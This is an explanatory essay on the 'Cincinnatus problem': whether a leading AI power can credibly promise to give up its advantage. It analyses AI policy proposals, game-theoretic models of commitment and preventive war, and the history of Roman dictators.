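# Can a leading AI power credibly promise to give up its advantage once the danger has passed?

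## What is the leading power being asked to promise?

Some plans for handling the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) depend on one country, coalition or company being far ahead of everyone else for a while. The leader would use its lead to keep dangerous systems in check, then give up that lead once the danger has passed. If others do not believe it will give up its lead, they have a reason to stop it before then.

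The Cincinnatus problem is the difficulty of trusting someone who takes exceptional power in an emergency to hand it back afterwards. It is named after Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, a Roman who did hand it back. According to the historian Livy, an enemy army had surrounded a Roman consul and his troops in 458 BC. The Senate's envoys found Cincinnatus working his small farm and told him that he was now dictator, an office with near-total authority for up to six months. He won the battle, resigned on the sixteenth day and went home. Much of this story is probably legend.

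In a January 2026 essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". The policy proposals, including his own, would give most of that power to particular actors first, rather than to humanity as a whole.

### How large a lead?

The worry is that the leading power could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way against all others and keep doing so. Smaller technological leads are common and usually don't call for a promise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in writing about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition from forthcoming work by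 Coates that makes duration explicit. Under that definition, the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can sustain that position indefinitely. Duration matters because a power that could win every dispute this year but would lose them next year has much less to give up.

Whether AI could give anyone such an advantage is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a country with sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence by designing new weapons, crippling its rivals' computer networks or running unusually skilful influence campaigns. Patell and Guest are doubtful. Deterrence holds as long as the victim of an attack can hit back, so the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear. That level is very low against a nuclear-armed rival,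 and the leader would need to be confident in its estimate of that harm before it acted. A set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once, and Coates concludes that they probably would not.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too. Sufficiently powerful AI might supply the factories and logistics as well, but Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI strong enough to overcome all those constraints.

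Today's lead is far from decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives an estimate of six to seven months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a larger future advantage, writing that a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He offers no calculation to support the comparison, but if progress speeds up, each month of lead will count for more than it does now.

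The leader still needs to make a promise despite these doubts. Foreign governments may fear a decisive advantage long before anyone knows whether it is possible, and Patell and Guest worry that this fear alone could tempt them into preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it becomes too strong to resist. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. But uncertainty also helps the leader. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs to decide that attacking is not worth it.

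### Three plans, and what becomes of the lead

Aschenbrenner made his claim in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. Patell and Guest also cite the series on the possibility that the American government and the AI companies may become much more closely entangled. A lead that began in a company could then end up with the state.

Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes an earlier form of Amodei's plan, in which democracies would first secure a lead in AI and use its benefits to induce autocracies not to attack them. AI would then break through censorship and improve education until the Chinese people themselves pushed through democratic reforms. The main change at the end of this plan is in the rival's government.

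In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turns this into a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny both to outsiders. They would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules and share the economic gains. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Over time, it would increase both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of being excluded. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes.

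The coalition's lead would end if every country joined, because no one would be left outside it. But Amodei gives no date or event at which the coalition would lift its restrictions on those who stay out, and he says it should be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Although he also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, a government that relies on surveillance and censorship to stay in power may see the entry condition as a demand to dissolve itself, and for such a government the lead has no end.

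Anthropic's paper is blunter. It describes two versions of 2028, and in the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is "commanding and expanding". China doesn't get the abilities that American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies who strengthen it further, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. Such a contest has no point at which the winner can stop competing. Anthropic does call the lead it wants "near-term", and writes of anchoring a democratic order "through the transition" to transformative AI, which could suggest a limited period, but it never says what would happen to the lead afterward.

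By the autumn of 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He expects a coordinated slowdown to allow time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists China must not overtake and backs tighter chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It also describes possible agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Even a full pause would not require the leader to give up its advantage,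 because it would still be ahead if both sides stopped where they were.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) stresses that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as insisting that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the United States would make its offer before becoming dominant and treat its lead as a fallback.

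### Not using it, sharing it, ending it

"Stepping back" can mean at least three different things, and a leader could keep one of these promises while breaking another.

The most modest promise is restraint, which means keeping an advantage but not using it to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest, who study this promise, call such use "trampling". They deliberately define the promise narrowly, so a restrained leader might still win every trade dispute and write most of the rules. Their aim is to make preventive war less likely, and for that a rival only needs to believe that it will survive. In their view, even this promise is hard to make credibly if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get the new capabilities.

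A leader might also promise to share benefits or power. Benefit-sharing gives others part of the wealth, services or technology that AI produces, while power-sharing gives them capabilities or control rights that let them resist or veto the leader. For example, cheap medicines from somebody else's AI would make a country healthier but wouldn't make it safer from the AI's owner. Amodei's coalition would offer its members some benefits and some power, since they would get economic gains as well as chips and a common defence.

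The promise in the Cincinnatus story is relinquishment, which means giving up an advantage so that others can again resist or check its former holder. Neither Amodei's coalition essay nor Anthropic's 2028 paper contains this promise. One attraction of Anthropic's preferred future is that America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression, which it can do only while the advantage lasts.

Relinquishment is also the hardest of the three to carry out. Cincinnatus gave back an office that had existed before him, and once he left it he was a farmer again. An AI lead consists of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), and what the engineers have learned. The leader could delete the weights and dismantle the data centres, but the engineers would still know how they built the systems, so the leader could rebuild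 them faster than the first time. Other countries would also have to verify that no copy of the weights survived.

The leader could instead try to raise the others up by giving them its models and methods. This makes sense if the danger has really passed. Otherwise the leader would be distributing the systems it took the lead to contain, so it matters who decides that the danger is over. Even with equal models, a country with more compute would have more power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. With roughly equal models, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If it kept its chips, it might also soon regain its lead in models. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart,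 which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast even if both start with equal models.

If the leader gave up the AI itself, it would still have whatever it had built in the meantime. Anthropic expects a lead in AI to widen leads in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials.

However, knowledge leaks, so an advantage may end without anybody having to end it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow American ones closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and pick up whatever else gets out. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as others can steal or copy most of it overnight. Patell and Guest point out that if rivals expect to catch up, a promise of restraint has to hold only until they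 do. This is a reason to hope that the leader's promise can be credible, but the plans above would stop much of the leakage. Anthropic wants to close these same channels. There are good reasons to do so while dangerous systems are around, since nobody can contain a model that spies can copy. But the better the leader guards its secrets, the more the end of its advantage depends on whether it keeps its promise.

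### Who would promise, and to whom

The promise would most likely come from a state, which in most of this literature means the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." He does not talk about the lead as a temporary burden. If a coalition made the promise, several governments would have to keep it, and any of them might change its mind.

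The leading power could also be a company, and companies are currently building the systems. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. He wants checks on both, and cites the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He also claims that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and only partly accepts it, replying that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. A commercial lead is also much less to give up than a decisive strategic advantage.

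A company's promise also may not bind the state. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and that the government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain formally independent. Rivals may see little distinction between a company and its state anyway. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind was a private firm.

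Rivals are the audience that could start a war over what the leading power promises, and the early signs of how they will react are poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Nothing in that reaction suggests that Beijing saw the proposal as an offer to give up an advantage.

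Allies and outsiders have other worries. Allies depend on the leader for chips and protection. They may fear abandonment as much as domination, and might not want the leader to give up its strength at all. Countries outside the coalition would lose less if the leader gave up its advantage, and they already have more to complain about. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that many developing countries are among the most exposed to AI's biological and cyber risks, and that they are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich countries design and then present to them.

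The leading power's own citizens also need a promise, because they may struggle to restrain a government that no foreign power can check. Amodei describes drone armies that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and surveillance systems that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. He proposes an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Neither would reassure foreign governments much, because the weapons could still be used abroad.

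## Why does the promise lose its force once the advantage exists?

The leading power would make its promise while other countries could still hurt it, but would have to keep it once they no longer could. This affects every version of the promise, from using the advantage with restraint to giving it up. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal, but both can foresee that one of them will later have a reason to break it.

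A government may sincerely promise today to give up its advantage and still find in five years that it would gain a great deal by breaking its word. The promise is credible only if others believe that keeping it will be in the government's interest when the time comes, or that breaking it will be impossible.

### Nobody to enforce the bargain

One way to be believed is to give up some of your own options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls seeing this repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously.

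An army can make its threat to fight believable by burning the bridge behind it, because it can't rebuild the bridge before the battle. A leading AI power would need to make a reassurance believable instead. Once it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could also undo most of the steps it had taken to bind itself.

People usually bind themselves by signing contracts, which courts enforce. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why this does not work for those who hold political power. The state enforces contracts, so when the people who control it make a deal with everyone else, no outside body can force them to honour it. This is why a theorem of Ronald Coase's does not carry over to politics. Under the theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on whatever produces the most in total, no matter who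 owns what at the start. If the same held in politics, rulers would choose the policies that made their country richest and take a share of the gains.

Acemoglu points out that both sides have a commitment problem. Rulers who keep their power can't commit to not using it, and if they give it up, citizens can't commit to paying them for it, because the former rulers can no longer insist on payment. Similarly, if other countries offered the leading power a permanent share of some resource for dismantling its AI lead, they could stop paying once it had done so. Even a leader that wanted to step down would therefore have a reason to keep part of its lead.

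Reputation can partly replace a court. Rulers and citizens deal with each other year after year, so a ruler may behave well today to avoid punishment later. In Acemoglu's model, this works only if there is not too much to seize at any one time. If the citizens produce a great deal, the ruler does better by taking all of it, and society may need taxes that discourage investment to limit the temptation. A decisive lead in AI would greatly increase the temptation and reduce the punishment.

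*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when some players had more of these options than others, or when using them meant redistributing political power. The result is encouraging for commitment devices in general, but an experimenter can enforce the rules of a laboratory game, and nobody has that role between countries.

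### Why a rival might attack early

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) compares states to two gunslingers without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, even though both would gain from doing so. In most long relationships, people keep their word partly because the other side can retaliate later. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, and a country that wrongly trusted a dominant power might not be able to either.

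Fearon then considers a country that is growing stronger, and asks whether its rival should attack before losing the chance. He assumes each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and that neither wants war for its own sake. War can still break out, because the rising country cannot commit to not using its future strength.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for when this happens. Suppose two countries divide a stream of benefits every year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the stream and give the rest to the winner. This year each country has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 40% of the original stream to each. Next year one country's chance will rise to 90%. From then on, it could expect 72% from fighting and would accept no less in a negotiation, which leaves its rival with at most 28%. A rival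 that cares about the long run will prefer to fight now for its 40%.

Fighting this year is wasteful, because both countries would do better under a permanent division of 55% to 45%. The rising country would gladly sign such an agreement, but next year it would have reason to break it and demand 72%. Even offering its rival everything in the first year wouldn't make up for the decades of poor terms that followed.

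If the rising country's chance of winning rose only to 70%, its rival could still get 44% in later years and would wait. In this example, war breaks out when the chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. During a slow shift, the rising country has many years to compensate its rival for the losses to come. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave little time for this.

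Fearon concludes from his model that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. His example is the growth of Russian power before 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon writes that a Russian promise to hold back would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

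A promise of restraint protects only a rival's survival. If Fearon is right, the rival might fully believe the promise and still have a motive for preventive war. That motive would be weaker, though, because few governments would risk nuclear war to avoid bad trade terms.

It is unclear how often this logic leads to war. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk the First World War, but was not enough to cause it. And the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, even though it could see that its nuclear monopoly would end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops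 superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The historical cases make such a risk plausible, but they give no good way to estimate its size.

Fearon also notes that a rising country may gain from handing over some of the sources of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. In the age of balance-of-power politics, European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make gains to compensate. For AI, this would mean sharing power. Patell and Guest ask the harder question of how a leader could reassure its rival while keeping its strength.

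### A game with a hidden type

Patell and Guest identify two ways powerful AI makes commitment harder. In the power shift problem, penalties that matter to an actor today may be trivial once it becomes far stronger. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt any government now, but it might matter little to one whose economy AI had made many times larger. In the type shift problem, the people in charge, or their aims, may change before it is time to keep the promise.

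They use a small game to study the promise. "Type" is game theorists' word for what a player is like underneath, which the other side can't observe. The game has three moves:

1. The leading power knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal of size m, which could be a promise with a penalty attached or some other costly gesture.
2. The rival sees the signal but not the leader's type, and chooses to attack or wait.
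3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. It then either exploits the advantage to end the rival's independence or leaves it unused.

Suppose that each side loses 20 in an early war (c in Patell and Guest's notation), an aggressive leader gains 60 from domination (V_D), and the rival loses 100 if dominated (V_B). Only the relative sizes matter. Peace is worth zero to everyone, and a restrained leader gains nothing from domination. With a promise that carries a penalty of m for breaking it, the payoffs are as follows.

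| What happens | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks early | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| The leader exploits its advantage | −m | 60 − m | −100 |
| The leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no penalty, an aggressive leader will exploit its advantage and gain 60. The rival will certainly lose 20 if it attacks and could lose 100 if it waits, so it will attack if it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive.

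An aggressive leader would announce that it is restrained, just as a restrained leader would. Fearon shows that when neither side loses anything by lying, each says whatever gets it the best treatment, so the other side learns nothing from it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warnings had little effect in Berlin even though Russia meant them.

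A penalty works better if it is large enough. An aggressive leader gains 60 by breaking its promise, so a penalty (m) of 40 still leaves it 20 ahead and doesn't deter it. At 60 it has nothing to gain, and above 60 it would lose. Both types of leader will then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely wait even though it still doesn't know which type it faces. Since both keep their word, neither ever incurs the penalty.

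Now suppose the leader's AI turns out to be more powerful than anyone expected, and domination becomes worth 600. An aggressive leader that breaks its promise loses 60 to the penalty and still gains 540. To deter it, the penalty would have to be ten times larger, and the two sides would have had to foresee this when they set the penalty.

The penalty may also shrink as the gain grows. A penalty worth 60 on the day of the promise might be worth 5 on the day the leader breaks it. Suppose other countries would stop trusting the leader, trading with it or joining its alliances. This would hurt a country that needs trade and allies, but Patell and Guest suggest that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system altogether, or just care less about how others treat it. The leader's own voters could punish it too, but only if they objected to a broken promise that had made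 their country stronger.

### Why an honest leader can't outspend a dishonest one

A leader might try to prove its good intentions by making an expensive sacrifice. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Quek's classification to sort such costly signals into four kinds, which differ in when the leader pays and whether good behaviour saves it the money.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does keeping the promise save the cost? | Example |
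|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now, with the chance of a refund | Yes | Assets left with a third party |

The game above used tied hands. Sunk costs fail because an aggressive leader will match any sacrifice a restrained leader is willing to make. A restrained leader wants to avoid a war in which it would lose 20, so it will sacrifice up to 20 to be believed. An aggressive leader wants to avoid the same war and also hopes to gain 60 afterwards, so it will sacrifice up to 80. Requiring a sacrifice above 80 would make the aggressive leader drop out, but the restrained leader would accept the war rather than sacrifice more than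 20.

The same reasoning applies to installment costs. An aggressive leader can keep paying them until it gets ahead, because they are the same whether or not it later dominates anyone.

A risky gesture can help show whether a threat is sincere. A country that is ready to fight has less to fear from moving its army to the border than one that is bluffing, so the bluffer may hold back. The incentives are reversed for promises of restraint, because an aggressive leading power has the most to gain from being trusted.

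Patell and Guest's proof assumes that a given sacrifice hurts both types of leader equally, but some sacrifices might not. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack would hurt a country more if it had been planning to attack. But scrapping weapons also changes what the leader can do later, so it isn't a pure sunk cost. Ordinary spending is much less informative. Patell and Guest give the example of paying researchers to make AI systems follow their published rules. Developers and governments want this anyway, so a rival can't conclude much from the spending.

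With reducible costs, the leader hands over something valuable at the start and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. For example, it could place assets in escrow with a third party. Unlike reputation, this doesn't require anyone to be willing or able to punish the leader later, provided that the leader can't simply take the assets back. The deposit must still be at least 60 to deter an aggressive leader, and 600 if domination becomes worth that much. The leader also risks losing both the deposit and the war costs, 80 in total, if the rival attacks anyway.

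In the basic game, an honest leader can't send any signal that a dishonest one wouldn't also send, even if the penalty for breaking a promise is enormous. An aggressive leader promises restraint because it would otherwise be attacked and lose 20, whereas after promising it can always keep its word and end up with zero.

Patell and Guest find an exception by assuming that an aggressive leader also suffers a loss, r, from leaving its advantage unused, because it dreads the day the rival builds powerful AI of its own. A signal that ties the leader's hands can then separate the two types, but only under two conditions. The penalty must be at least 80, the value of domination plus the cost of war, so that breaking the promise is no better than an early war. And r must be at least 20, so that keeping the promise is no better either. An aggressive leader for whom both conditions held would be willing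 to fight now and wouldn't bother to promise anything.

A government that met these conditions would be unusual. It would fear a future rival so much that it would choose a war it might lose over a dominant position it had promised not to use. The result is also of limited use, because the rival learns the truth about an aggressive leader and attacks it at once. When a large penalty makes both types of leader keep the promise, the rival learns nothing about the leader and there is no war. For keeping the peace, making the penalty large enough probably matters more than finding out which type the leader is.

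### When the people or their aims change

The leader's type, assumed fixed so far, can change. An American president can serve only two elected terms, so a successor may well have to keep a promise made early in the development of powerful AI. Even the same officials may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest note that no one in government has ever experienced the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival may assume the worst about how officials will respond to it.

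In an extended version of the game, a restrained leader has a chance, p, of turning aggressive before it gets ahead. The rival expects to lose p times 100 if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most c/V_B = 20/100 = 0.2. A one-in-four chance that the next government will be aggressive would be enough to cause a war, even if everyone trusts the present one.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the rival would lose by attacking. A country that expected nuclear retaliation might put its losses at 80, and would then attack only if the chance of aggression was above 80%. If it thought it could cripple the leader's data centres by sabotage and lose only 5, a 6% chance would be enough for it to act. People who disagree about how likely a preventive war is may partly be disagreeing about the size of these losses.

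This part of the argument has a gap. Patell and Guest's calculation assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage, but earlier in the same game they show that a penalty of 60 or more deters aggressive leaders. If that penalty is still in place, an aggressive leader has nothing to gain from breaking the promise, and the rival can wait however likely the leader is to turn aggressive.

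The rival needs to know how likely it is that the leader's gain from domination will exceed the penalty when the time comes. Suppose the penalty is 80 and the next government is certain to be aggressive, so p is 100%. That government has a 90% chance of valuing domination at 60 and a 10% chance of valuing it at 600. The rival should attack under Patell and Guest's rule. But the government would break the promise only if it valued domination at 600, so the rival's expected loss from waiting is 10, and it does better to wait.

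So changes in type matter when the penalty is too small to deter some government that might plausibly come to power. If the penalty is large enough to deter nearly all of them, a rival doesn't have to predict the character of every future president, which makes the type shift problem easier in one way. But the power shift problem makes it harder to set a large enough penalty. If AI raises the value of domination tenfold, even moderately aggressive governments will have a reason to break the promise.

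The rule also understates the risk the leader poses, because it assumes the rival knows that the leader starts out restrained. But if restrained and aggressive leaders make the same promise, the promise does not help the rival tell them apart. If the penalty is too small to deter anyone, the rival must also allow for the chance that the leader was aggressive all along. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the present government is aggressive, and a 15% chance that a restrained government would become so. The total risk is 23.5%, so the rival attacks, even though the 15% chance of a change was below the threshold.

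Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help a little, because a rival that keeps talking to the leader's officials may notice if their aims begin to change. But if the rival learned of a change just before the leader got ahead, it would have very little time to respond, and war might be its only option.

### How doubt helps

The game puts the leader in a hard position by assuming that the decisive advantage is certain to arrive. A real rival would doubt that, and the game's numbers show how much those doubts could help the leader.

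Suppose the rival gives a 50% chance to each of three things: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the leading power will get one, and that it will abuse the advantage if it does. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is 12.5%. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 12.5, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking, so it waits even though it thinks a dominant leader would be as likely as not to destroy its independence.

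So a commitment device can be imperfect as long as it keeps the total risk below 20%. In this example, the rival's doubts about the technology already account for most of the reduction in risk, but those doubts can disappear. If the rival became 80% sure that the advantage was possible and 80% sure that the leader would get it, the total risk would rise to 32%. To bring it back below the threshold, the leader would have to persuade its rival that the chance of abuse was no more than about 31%. If the rival had no technical doubts left, that chance would have to be 20% or lower. The device would therefore have to become more convincing as the leader came closer to dominance, which is also when the power shift problem makes most penalties less effective.

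The 12.5% risk also depends on the assumption that the three things are independent. A rival that discovered a secret American AI project might conclude both that the United States was closer to an advantage than expected and that it had worse intentions. In the extreme case, where either all three things happen or none do, the risk would be 50%.

Efforts to reassure a rival can also remove some of the doubt that was holding it back. Patell and Guest discuss changing the rules for secret American weapons programmes to give Congress closer oversight of weapons derived from AI, but warn that a rival might take the change as a sign that such weapons are on the way. Suppose the change lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 50% to 40%, but raised its estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 50% to 70%. With a third factor in the calculation held at 50%,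 the total risk would rise from 12.5% to 14%. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this added risk, because a change in oversight rules is weak evidence that anyone is close to a decisive advantage. That seems right for modest reforms. A more drastic step, such as handing over a large part of the country's chips, would be much harder to explain unless the leader believed it was about to become dominant.

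More information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. At first the British government did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and it made concessions hoping to satisfy him. As it learned more, it became surer that it could not satisfy him, and war became more likely. If a leading AI power is aggressive, better information about its intentions will likewise make its rival more willing to fight. Transparency helps to prevent war only if the leading power has good intentions or faces penalties that would restrain it anyway.

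### Binding the leader without weakening it

All this suggests that the leader should bind itself early and tightly, before the gains from domination grow and while other countries can still make demands. But in these plans the leader is supposed to use its advantage to contain a danger, and the game leaves that danger out. The players in the game lose nothing when the leader binds itself, as long as it keeps its promise.

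The abilities a rival fears may be the ones the leader needs to counter the danger. An AI system that can find and shut down a dangerous system running on foreign computers could probably also shut down a foreign army's computers. Patell and Guest consider a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes a later abuse of power very difficult or impossible rather than just discouraging it. For example, the leader might guarantee that its AI systems lack the skills needed for domination. But ordinary scientific research can also lead to weapons, so a complete guarantee might have to restrict research too, including research that would help counter the danger.

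Guarantees about how AI systems behave have a different drawback. A rival would want assurance that the leader couldn't later retrain its systems to attack. The leader would have to make its systems' behaviour very hard to change, and pass the restriction on to every later system that those systems helped to build. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents. If the leader gave its systems the wrong goals, the guarantee could stop it from correcting them.

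The rival would also need to verify all this. It would have to examine the leader's most capable systems and confirm that no others were hidden in secret data centres. The more it saw, the more it and any spies among its inspectors might learn about how to build such systems. Inspection could therefore spread the dangerous systems that the leader sought its advantage partly to contain.

The leader could accept strict limits with an exception for emergencies, which would let it lift them if the danger became severe, but someone would have to decide when that had happened. If the leader decided, the rival would again have to trust its word. A rival with a veto could refuse, delay, or demand something in exchange while the danger grew.

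The rival also has something to lose here, since a dangerous AI system might not stay within the leader's borders. Suppose an unrestricted leader has a 30% chance of abusing its advantage and a 10% chance of failing to contain the danger, and either would be a disaster for the rival. If the two are independent, the rival's total risk of disaster is 37%. If a strict commitment device reduces the chance of abuse to 10% but increases the chance of failure to 30%, the rival can trust the leader much more, but its total risk is still 37%.

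## What have rulers, states and AI companies done after promising to give up power?

Some holders of exceptional power have given it up despite the incentives to keep it. Most Roman dictators did, and in modern times one government dismantled its own nuclear weapons. Many other leaders made similar promises but stayed in power.

### The Roman dictatorship

Cincinnatus was unusual mainly because he resigned so quickly. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men. None of them seized the state or led a major violent revolt.

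A Roman dictator received a task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. Custom required him to resign when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. He had almost complete authority within his task and much less outside it. In 494 BC, the dictator Manius Valerius defeated a foreign enemy and then urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented common people. When it refused, he resigned, and the people cheered him. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual meant to ward off disease, but began raising an army for a war instead. He had to resign before he could march, and he faced prosecution the following year.

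The six-month limit on Roman dictators may have been looser than textbooks suggest. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2021) finds only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to stay in office beyond his mandate. But some dictators served for more than six months, and Wilson thinks the fixed term probably fell into disuse early on. People expected a dictator to leave when the job was done rather than after a fixed time. That worked because other Romans could usually see for themselves whether an enemy army had gone home.

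Historians usually accept that Cincinnatus existed and was dictator in 458 BC, though they question some of the details in Livy's account. He supposedly held the office again in 439 BC and gave it up after 21 days, but the dictator that year may have been a relative. The Romans only began writing their own history around 200 BC, some 250 years after Cincinnatus first resigned, which left plenty of time for the story to be embellished. The dictatorships of the third century BC are better evidence than these early stories.

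Even if every story were true, we would learn little from them about how trustworthy the dictators were. Devereaux argues that they didn't have the means to overthrow the state. The other officials stayed in their posts and could refuse to cooperate. A dictator couldn't pass laws without an assembly, and he had no authority over the tribunes, who protected the common people and could block his actions. His soldiers were citizens who also voted, so he would have had to persuade them to abolish their own assemblies, and six months was too short to win their personal loyalty.

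He also had little to gain by staying, since clinging to power would get him a few more months in office at most. If he solved the crisis and left early, he earned a reputation that helped him for the rest of his career. In the terms of Patell and Guest's game, domination was worth very little to him and the penalty for attempting it was high, so even an aggressive dictator would probably have left office.

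### When the constraints had gone

The Romans appointed no dictators for more than a century after 202 BC. Their wars had moved far from the city, and they found it practical to give ordinary commanders longer terms instead. As a result, a general could spend years with the same army.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who marched on Rome twice, gave up power. After he took the city in 82 BC, an assembly passed a law making him dictator while his soldiers were killing thousands of his opponents. He could make laws by himself, the tribunes could not stop him, and his appointment had no time limit. Devereaux regards this as a new office that reused the old title of dictator.

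Sulla then resigned. Of the Romans discussed here, he came closest to giving up power that nobody could have taken from him, so his case deserves some weight. He seems to have sincerely believed in the Republic and thought he had finished repairing it. Leaving was also fairly safe, because many of his enemies were dead and he had legal immunity for everything he had done.

Sulla's resignation did not restore the old constraints. His own former lieutenants later repealed key parts of his reforms, but anyone with an army could still use the method he had invented for taking power, and Julius Caesar did much the same in 49 BC. A leading AI power that dismantled its data centres would face a similar problem, because it would already have shown everyone, including its own later governments, what such a lead could do and how to get one.

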